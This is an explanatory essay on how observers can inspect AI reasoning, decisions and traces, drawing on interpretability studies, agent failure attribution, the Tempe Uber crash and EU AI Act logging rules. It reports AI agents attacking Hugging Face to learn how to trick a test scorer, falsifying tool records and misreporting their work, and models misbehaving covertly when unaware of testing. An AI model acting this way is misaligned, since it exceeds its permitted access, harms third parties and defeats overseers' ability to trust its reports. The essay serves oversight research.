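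The exact rates should be treated with caution, because even the general topics in such descriptions are right only about 64% of the time, according to The Decoder. When an activation is about a dramatic scenario, the copy of the model that writes the descriptions might also infer that somebody is running a test. But the J-lens, a different method, also found words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, and removing these representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour. So the model probably does recognise tests, and this recognition can influence its behaviour.

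A model's written remarks about being tested can also affect its behaviour. The Decoder describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from a model's reasoning, and less common when they added them. If a model recognises tests without writing about it, someone who reads only the text can't tell whether it behaved well because it was being tested.

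OpenAI said in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had fallen. One possible cause of such a decline is that the model does more of its work in activations, which would make the second premise doubtful. Longer written reasoning may help in that case. Another is that the model's words have drifted from their usual meaning, which would cast doubt on the third premise, and longer reasoning would then only give monitors more text to misread.

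*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer). Another language model grades both. This takes little enough compute to do regularly, but the grader has no access to the model's activations, and a fluent false account could score well on both measures. Resampling would be a useful check on the scores, although it takes far more compute.

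Developers can also make this evidence less reliable without meaning to. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that technical and commercial pressures could make it impossible to monitor a model's reasoning this way, and recommends considering monitorability in decisions about development and deployment. Korbak and colleagues explain how such pressures can arise in training. Rewarding a model for shorter or less offensive reasoning can make the text a less accurate record of how it reached its answer. They add that even training that rewards only the final answer for looking good can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

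Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing the reasoning to users. Users could report problems the developer missed, but showing them the reasoning would also give the developer a reason to train it to look safe. The insurer could make the same mistake on a small scale by showing customers the assistant's notes and then training the assistant to write notes that drew fewer complaints.

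## Decision-making

The insurance assistant has to pay the claim, refuse it or refer it to a person, whatever it writes in its notes. A system makes a decision when it selects one option over others that were open. An option is open if the system represents it and would select it under a different assessment of the options. An observer can test both conditions by looking for the options inside the system and by changing how the system assesses them.

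Deciding is easy to confuse with predicting, planning and responding in a fixed way. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, such as that a customer will complain, and making one doesn't involve choosing anything. Planning means working out the consequences of actions before choosing one. People can decide without planning, for instance when they pick a queue at random, and a route planner can plan a trip that nobody takes. A fixed response ties one action to one situation, so there is no alternative to choose.

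A thermostat with four rules has only fixed responses. At 65 degrees with the furnace off, one rule applies and turns the furnace on, and the thermostat has no representation of the option to leave it off. A Soar program that stacks blocks does decide, because it represents six possible moves and compares its preferences among them, even though the moves tie and it picks one at random.

A language model choosing its next word is a less clear case. Sampling a token is a decision about words, but choosing "dropped" over "knocked" does not decide the claim. If the next token is "pay" or "refuse", sampling it may decide the claim, or it may only express a choice the model made many tokens earlier. An observer therefore has to specify which decision she is looking for.

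A chess network gives a probability to every legal move, and the software can play the most probable one. In training, these probabilities are predictions of how much a search program would explore each move, so the same number can be both a prediction and the basis for a choice. The output shows the options but not whether the network plans. An enormous table of positions and probabilities could produce the same output without working out any consequences, so finding out requires looking inside the network.

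### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network processes each position once to produce move probabilities, and it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Leela is a transformer that treats each square as a token, so the researchers could look in the h4 token for information about the rook's move before any of these moves had been played.

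The researchers used activation patching. For each puzzle, they changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, then copied the activation at one square from the altered position into the original one. Patching the square of the third move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

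Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one of its attention weights to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

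This is strong evidence of look-ahead on hard puzzles, but only along a single line of play, and a decision also involves alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if the later consequences of both lines affect the choice. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line, and Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

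The network can find a good plan and still not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a version of the logit lens to Leela and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. The usual signs of look-ahead were present, and Leela could find the rest of the winning line if someone played the first move for it. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles Leela replaced the right move with a quiet one. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

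Leela has a second output that estimates the chances of winning. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move Leela chose. The researchers obtained these estimates by showing Leela the two resulting positions, which are easier to judge once reached than in advance, so the estimates don't show that Leela rated its move as worse when choosing it. Still, an auditor who read the winning move in a middle layer and looked no further would have predicted the wrong decision.

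### Two routes in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to help choose its actions.

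In one study of an agent playing a box-pushing puzzle, linear probes were trained to predict from the network's activations, for each square, which way the agent would next enter it and which way it would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when the network had extra time before its first move.

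To test whether these plans affect behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a direction towards the long route at its start. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Layer | Agent's own route | Random directions | Route of a box | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
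| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely between repetitions, so the smallest gap, for boxes in layer 1, is the least convincing. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples in which the arrows first trace a blocked route and then change, so it is weaker than the evidence that the agent follows its plans.

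In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted the pushes of a similar network up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They looked for a mechanism that compares the values of rival plans, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't have one.

A second paper on the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), read the network's activations directly instead of training probes. It found sets of activations that each represent movement in one direction, with one number per square. On a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes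 stayed active.

This is the clearest example of a decision inside a trained network in any of these studies, because an observer can see both options and the mechanism that selects one. The earlier failure to find a comparison was probably due to the method. But the network has only about 1.3 million weights, and its plans are laid out on a grid that matches the board, so they are much easier to find than plans in a language model.

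### A planned rhyme

To write a rhyming couplet, a language model has to prepare the rhyme before it reaches the end of the line. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced the J-lens vector for "fight" with the one for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light".

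A vector for "light" should make the model more likely to write "light", but here it also changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning". This suggests that the model chooses words that lead to the planned rhyme. A simpler explanation is that "morning" and "light" often occur together, so the vector may make both more likely. A better test would use a rhyme word that requires a different sentence structure but doesn't often occur with any particular word. Even if the model plans the rhyme, the swap doesn't show that it considered "light" or any other rhyme before it chose "fight".

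### Repeat or switch

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model an explicit choice between A and B. They listed past choices, ending with A, and told the model that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. They then asked it to consider whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and to answer with a single letter. The model chose A after the happy outcome and B after the sad one.

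At the full stop that ends the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Both prompts name both strategies, so the lens wasn't just repeating the text. The researchers then swapped the strategy vectors between the two prompts. The happy prompt now produced B and the sad prompt produced A.

This experiment passes the causal test for an inspectable stage. The researchers read the strategy before the model answered and changed it, and the model gave the answer that the new strategy calls for. The change worked in both directions, whereas damage to the model or a bias toward one letter could explain only one of the two results. The experiment provides less evidence about what a reading might miss. Gurnee and colleagues present it as an example, and their larger test of such swaps used factual questions.

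It is also very different from a decision with real stakes, since nothing happens after the model answers. The prompt names both strategies, and the reported outcome almost dictates which one to use, so the model may be applying a simple rule of repeating after a happy outcome and switching after a sad one. The insurance assistant would have to identify its own options, weigh the policy against doubtful evidence, and perhaps ask for another photo before any money is paid. Its strategy might not be expressible in a single word, or might be so well practised that it bypasses the J-space.

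### When the system settles a choice

An assistant that gives reasons for a refusal may have decided to refuse before it wrote them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether this happens when models decide whether to call a tool. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted the decision with very high confidence before the model started its answer, and in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When steering reversed the decision, the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice instead of resisting it.

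Answers to questions can show the same pattern. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Cox and colleagues decoded the final answer from the last token before the reasoning. They scored above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steering reversed more than half of the answers.

These findings show that early activations contain information about the eventual choice and can influence it, but not that the choice is already final. If a customer reports the damage on day 40, anyone who knows the 14-day rule can predict a refusal from her email. A probe might also predict the refusal by detecting that the report was late, before the model has applied the rule.

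*Why2Speak* (2026) examined models that decide whether to act or hold back, and compared a probe's predictions with predictions from the text alone as a control. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe scored 0.64 to 0.68, which is not clearly better than the 0.631 from the text. At the end, it scored 0.976. The models may therefore have made this choice late, although a probe at the end may be detecting a conclusion that the model has just written down.

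A probe meant to detect a decision can also pick up a word the model is about to write. For example, a probe for refusal may respond to the coming word "refuse" when the assistant is about to write "I could refuse, but the policy covers this". *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) recommends training a second probe for the next option the model will mention, and checking that the signal for the final answer remains after controlling for that option. This problem doesn't explain every early reading, since the study found a strong signal for the final answer in Qwen3-8B before the model had written any option.

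Other researchers interrupt the reasoning and force the model to answer at once. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses this method to look for a boundary sentence, after which the answer stays the same. It warns that such a boundary may not exist, or may look quite different, in agents that use tools over many steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that, on calculations that involve carrying digits, the model's forced answer usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end of its reasoning.

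These studies use "commitment" for several different things, which need different tests:

| Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|
| A probe predicts the final choice | The activations contain enough information to predict it |
| The model makes the same choice when someone interrupts it | The model currently favours it |
| The choice survives a good argument for another option | The model had probably settled it |

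The third test is the most relevant to the customer. An auditor could take an argument for paying that the assistant wrote in another run, insert it into the reasoning, and let the assistant continue. If it still refuses, it had probably decided to refuse before it wrote its stated reasons. The auditor needs to be able to edit and restart the reasoning, but she doesn't need to see the weights. She should also check that such arguments can change the assistant's decision on less clear-cut claims, since it might ignore any inserted text.

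### Which alternatives the system considered

If ordinary code collects and scores the assistant's proposals, a log can record that the code compared "pay" with "refer" and that the assistant never proposed asking for another photo. Options that the model considered and dropped before writing its proposals won't appear in the log.

The weights and activations reveal more about decisions, but mainly in systems like the Sokoban network. In the repeat-or-switch experiment, the J-lens showed only the appropriate strategy strongly at the end of the prompt. The model may have compared the two strategies earlier, or it may have gone straight from "sad" to "switch". Suppressing the leading option can reveal a replacement, as in the preeclampsia case, but not whether the model had compared the two options.

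With access to the outputs alone, an observer can still learn which alternatives a system investigated, if the task makes it gather its own evidence. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game with four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the biased one. Only the final answer counts, so the researchers could separate two kinds of error:

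- sampling loss = success of the best possible player − success of a perfect reasoner who has only this player's evidence
- inference loss = success of that perfect reasoner − this player's actual success

The best possible player succeeds in 67.8% of games, and people succeeded in about 61%. Extended reasoning reduced the language models' inference loss by 10.9 percentage points on average, but their sampling loss by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions from their evidence as well as people did or better, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press.

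The insurance assistant could fail in the same two ways, by asking for the wrong photo or by misjudging the right one. An insurer could build test claims with known causes to find out which happens more often. For a real claim, nobody knows the best sequence of questions, so these formulas don't apply directly.

### What the system valued

A simple way to study what a system values is to offer it many pairs of options and see whether its choices are consistent. If the assistant prefers paying to referring, and referring to refusing, it should also prefer paying to refusing. A utility function gives each option a number so that the preferred option always has the higher one. If the assistant instead prefers refusing to paying, its preferences go in a circle and no such numbers exist. A stricter test uses gambles. For a choice with a probability p of outcome a, and otherwise outcome b, the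 expected utility rule is:

- U(gamble) = p × U(a) + (1 − p) × U(b)

*Utility Engineering* (2025) applies this approach to language models and reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences. It interprets these preferences as emergent value systems that shape the models' decisions. The method needs only a model's outputs, and a developer could use it to discover an unwanted preference that nobody had thought to ask about directly.

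It is more doubtful that coherent choices reflect values inside the model. A utility function summarises choices, and a system can make coherent choices without computing anything like one. Even the thermostat behaves as if it valued temperatures around 70 degrees. Models also state these preferences in response to questions, so the preferences may not predict what an agent does when it can transfer money.

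The Sokoban network shows that a summary of a system's choices can differ from the mechanism that produces them. Its training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, and it generally takes the shorter of two routes. A utility function fitted to its choices would therefore include a penalty for distance. But Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found no such penalty in the activations that represent its routes. The network extends every route by a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects the box to the target first and suppresses the longer one. They used this knowledge to make the network take the longer route, which a utility function fitted to its ordinary choices would not have predicted.

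Researchers can test whether particular factors influence a language model's choice. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" in the J-lens when the model's output didn't mention them. Such a word could name a motive or describe the situation in the prompt, so the reading alone doesn't show what the model was pursuing.

A training experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. Removing these representations undid most of the improvement, so they were influencing what the model did. But the researchers knew which words to look for because they had trained the principles in. With access to the weights, an auditor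 who suspects that the insurance assistant puts the insurer's costs above the policy could look for words about cost in the J-space and remove their representations. If the assistant then paid more of the valid claims it had refused, while its other decisions stayed the same, she would have good evidence for her suspicion. If nothing changed, she would have learned little, as with other failed J-lens interventions.

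## Following an error through the whole system

An auditor who studies only the insurance assistant's decision may look for the fault in the wrong place. If the assistant misreads a photo, notes "customer sent an undamaged box" in the file and retrieves that note a week later, refusing the claim is a sensible response to the information it has. The error began in perception and reached the decision through memory, so the auditor has to trace the claim back through all the stages to find it.

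### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, using data that Uber supplied from the car's logs.

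The system had separate modules. Perception software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Prediction software estimated where the object would go, based on its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. Planning software then adjusted the steering and speed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

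| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
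| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, but that alone doesn't explain the crash, since a car also has to avoid a bicycle that is crossing the road. The more important fault was in how the system used its memory. It tracked her across the road for several seconds, but whenever her classification changed, the prediction software ignored all her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing. Calculating velocity from positions requires at least two of them, so after each change the software treated her as stationary or assumed that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

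Classifying her correctly for a moment would not have been enough either. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their observed movement that they would cross, but only if it continually classified them as pedestrians.

The last fault was in the braking rules. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It didn't alert her when the delay began. If the collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the system slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the impact.

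The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of which fault mattered most. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the woman and needed about 42 metres to stop within its braking limits, so a correct prediction then could still have prevented the crash. At 1.2 seconds, when the system suppressed braking, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 40, so it could no longer stop in time within those limits.

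### What the separate modules let investigators find

Each module passed a few named values to the next, so the investigators could compare them with what was happening on the road. Without a record of these values, the late braking might have looked like a failure to detect the pedestrian, although the radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

The log also shows a fault that a test of any one module could miss. The rule connecting classification to prediction treated an object with a new label as a new object with no history. Changing a label as new data arrive is reasonable, and so is predicting that a newly detected bicycle with no history will travel along its lane. Someone who inspects perception, memory and decision-making separately may therefore find that each works as designed and still not understand why the whole system fails.

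The published timeline shows each change of label but not what in the sensor data caused it. The driving log also could not explain the operator's part in the crash. NTSB investigators used phone records and a camera inside the car to establish that she had been streaming a video on her phone. The agency does not assign blame, but it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

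Engineers can also test causes by running logged sensor data through different software. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test of this kind that Uber ran with a September 2018 version of its software. This version kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, and no longer suppressed braking. Uber reported that it would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. But the new version also contained other changes, so the test can't show how much each one contributed. Adding the changes one at a time would have been more informative.

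### Driving systems trained end to end

An end-to-end driving system replaces some or all of these modules with a single trained network. In an early example from 2016, engineers at the chip maker Nvidia trained a network to turn images from a front-facing camera directly into steering commands. Nobody specifies which objects such a network should recognise or what it should remember about them.

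This design could have avoided the fault in Tempe. Training can preserve any information that improves driving, so a network could learn to track something moving across the road without first deciding whether it is a bicycle. But it could also learn a bad rule for what to ignore, and no engineer could find that rule by reading the code. After a crash, the log might contain only the camera images and the steering commands. Investigators could still edit the images and rerun the network, or train probes to read its activations, but they would have to work out what the network represented before they could look for the first mistake. The network is also harder to repair, because retraining it to brake sooner may change how it drives in other situations, whereas Uber could remove the one-second delay directly.

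Some designs combine the two approaches. UniAD, a research system from 2023, has separate components for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but its developers trained them together. Engineers can display the objects it tracks and the paths it predicts, much as in the Tempe timeline. But the components exchange vectors, and the display shows only part of the information in them. An investigator who sees that the system tracked a pedestrian correctly still has to test whether the planning component used that information.

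### What an agent's trace leaves out

A language agent's trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, model outputs, memory accesses, tool calls and actions in one run. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that records such events and separates what the model proposes from what the host program allows it to do. For the insurance assistant, such a record could show that the model proposed a refusal, a rule allowed it without human approval, and the software then sent the letter. The separation matters because a bad proposal is a different fault from a permission rule that let it through.

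The trace doesn't record why the model proposed the refusal. An engineer could check each value in the short list that Uber's prediction software received, but the assistant's model might receive 10,000 tokens at once, any of which could have influenced the refusal. Any written reasoning in the trace may omit the factor that mattered, so finding the cause requires the same kind of rerun as testing whether the model used a retrieved note.

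### Naming the agent is easier than naming the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure by reading the log. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call an error decisive if the failed run would have succeeded with that one action corrected and the later actions following correctly. If several errors qualify, they use the earliest.

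This definition favours early mistakes, because it also assumes that the agents make no new ones afterwards. Under it, the error behind the Tempe crash would probably be one of the early ones in classification or prediction, rather than the operator's inattention, which the NTSB named as the probable cause. Both answers could be right, since an engineer repairing software needs a different answer from an agency trying to prevent crashes.

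Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures by hand, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. GPT-4o then tried to find the same agent and step in three ways. Averaged over hand-built and automatically generated systems, with and without the correct answer to the original task, the results were:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
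| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first error | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the error | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

One method was best at identifying the agent that caused a failure and another was best at identifying the step, but even the best score for steps was barely better than guessing. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero on steps. They were more useful for finding patterns across failures. For the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, so a developer could learn which agent to improve first even though many individual results were wrong.

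Newer models do better, but they still miss the exact step in most cases. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six leading models on long runs. On software engineering tasks, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. In *DeFA* (2026), three models that read the original 184 logs one step at a time found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases and came within three steps in about 60%.

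A guess that narrowly misses the faulty step can save an engineer a lot of reading. But she may still not know which function failed, because the assistant might describe a photo, retrieve a note and decide the claim in three consecutive steps.

Sometimes a failure has no faulty step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined runs from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents by the final state of a database. It looked for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Most failures contained no such change, because the agent had left something out. The insurance assistant could fail in the same way by never asking for a second photo, and no entry in its trace would be wrong.

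Researchers have also tried to obtain more reliable labels by causing the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes a collection of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a run that had succeeded. This gives good evidence that the inserted error caused the failure, but inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports evidence of this in another collection, which mixes the two kinds. A classifier that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, but only because it did better on the inserted errors, while doing worse on the natural ones. A classifier may therefore score well by spotting sentences that look out of place, without checking whether one step contradicts another.

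### Reconstructing the Hugging Face agents' motives

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tried to establish what the agents did and why. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on it at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. About 1,200 agents took part in these exchanges, and about 700 joined the attack.

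The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly inferred from a paper about the test that its automatic scorer would check how they obtained each one. The investigators found that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Someone who saw only their actions might have concluded that they wanted to steal the answers. The investigators could trace the attack back to the mistaken inference only because they had the agents' reasoning and messages.

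The messages make this account more credible than private reasoning alone would, because the agents acted on them and hundreds of agents organised work around the same false belief. But OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't query it or rerun its reasoning without the false belief to see whether it still joined the attack.

Their records were also incomplete and partly false. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had deliberately falsified, whereas any faults in the Uber car's logs would have been unintentional. The falsifications that investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out tampering they had missed.

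*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This finding is less secure than the one about the scorer, because the investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts, and these often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One of them summarized an agent's misleading account of its own work without making clear that the account was deceptive. Errors like this would make deception look rarer than it was.

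The investigators' agreement with OpenAI kept them from examining how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents accepted assignments from one another because training had taught them to collaborate, but nobody tested this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether misbehaviour originated in particular training runs. A trace of the incident can't show this because it starts after training has ended.

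A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for "NTSB-level access" in future cases. The NTSB does have more independence than METR had. Congress requires it to investigate accidents, while METR worked by invitation and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR reports that, apart from redactions it notes, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. But the NTSB also depended on Uber for the car's data, so even an investigator with legal powers needs the company to keep good records and be able to interpret them.

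### What the law and technical standards require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the time of each use, the database searched and the input that produced a match. For other high-risk systems, a provider could therefore comply without logging every prompt, retrieved note or intermediate result.

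Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities, its limits and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. After an amendment in 2026, both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most kinds of listed high-risk system. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't specify how to check that these elements are the ones that produced the output.

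The customer with the broken lamp would probably have none of these protections, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not parcel claims. The Act also leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines measurable, testable levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system can score well for users, who may need only a clear explanation, and badly for investigators, who need something like an aircraft's flight recorder. This fits the idea that a stage is inspectable only for a particular observer with specified access.

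Suppose the insurer nevertheless kept a much fuller trace than the law requires. For each function, it would contain some of the content an auditor needs:

| Function | What the trace contains | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The photo and the assistant's description | Whether the model registered damage it didn't describe |
| Memory | The search and the notes it returned | Which notes the model used, and what it recalled from its weights |
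| Deduction | The policy, the stated facts and any written steps | Steps that the model carried out only in its activations |
| Induction | The example claims and any stated rule | Whether the model follows that rule on new claims |
| Abduction | The causes the assistant wrote down | Causes it represented but never mentioned |
| Decision | The proposals, their scores and the action | When the model settled on the action, and what would have changed it |

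The middle column helps with the first of the four questions, whether the observer can read the stage's content. To find out whether that content affected the outcome, the auditor has to change it and rerun the assistant, so the insurer must keep the exact model version, its settings and the results its tools returned. To estimate what the trace misses, she needs test claims whose correct readings she already knows, and often access to the activations. Article 12 does not expressly require a company to keep an old model for such tests. If the insurer replaces the model before the customer complains, the auditor may be unable to find out which line of the trace caused the refusal, even if she can read all of it.
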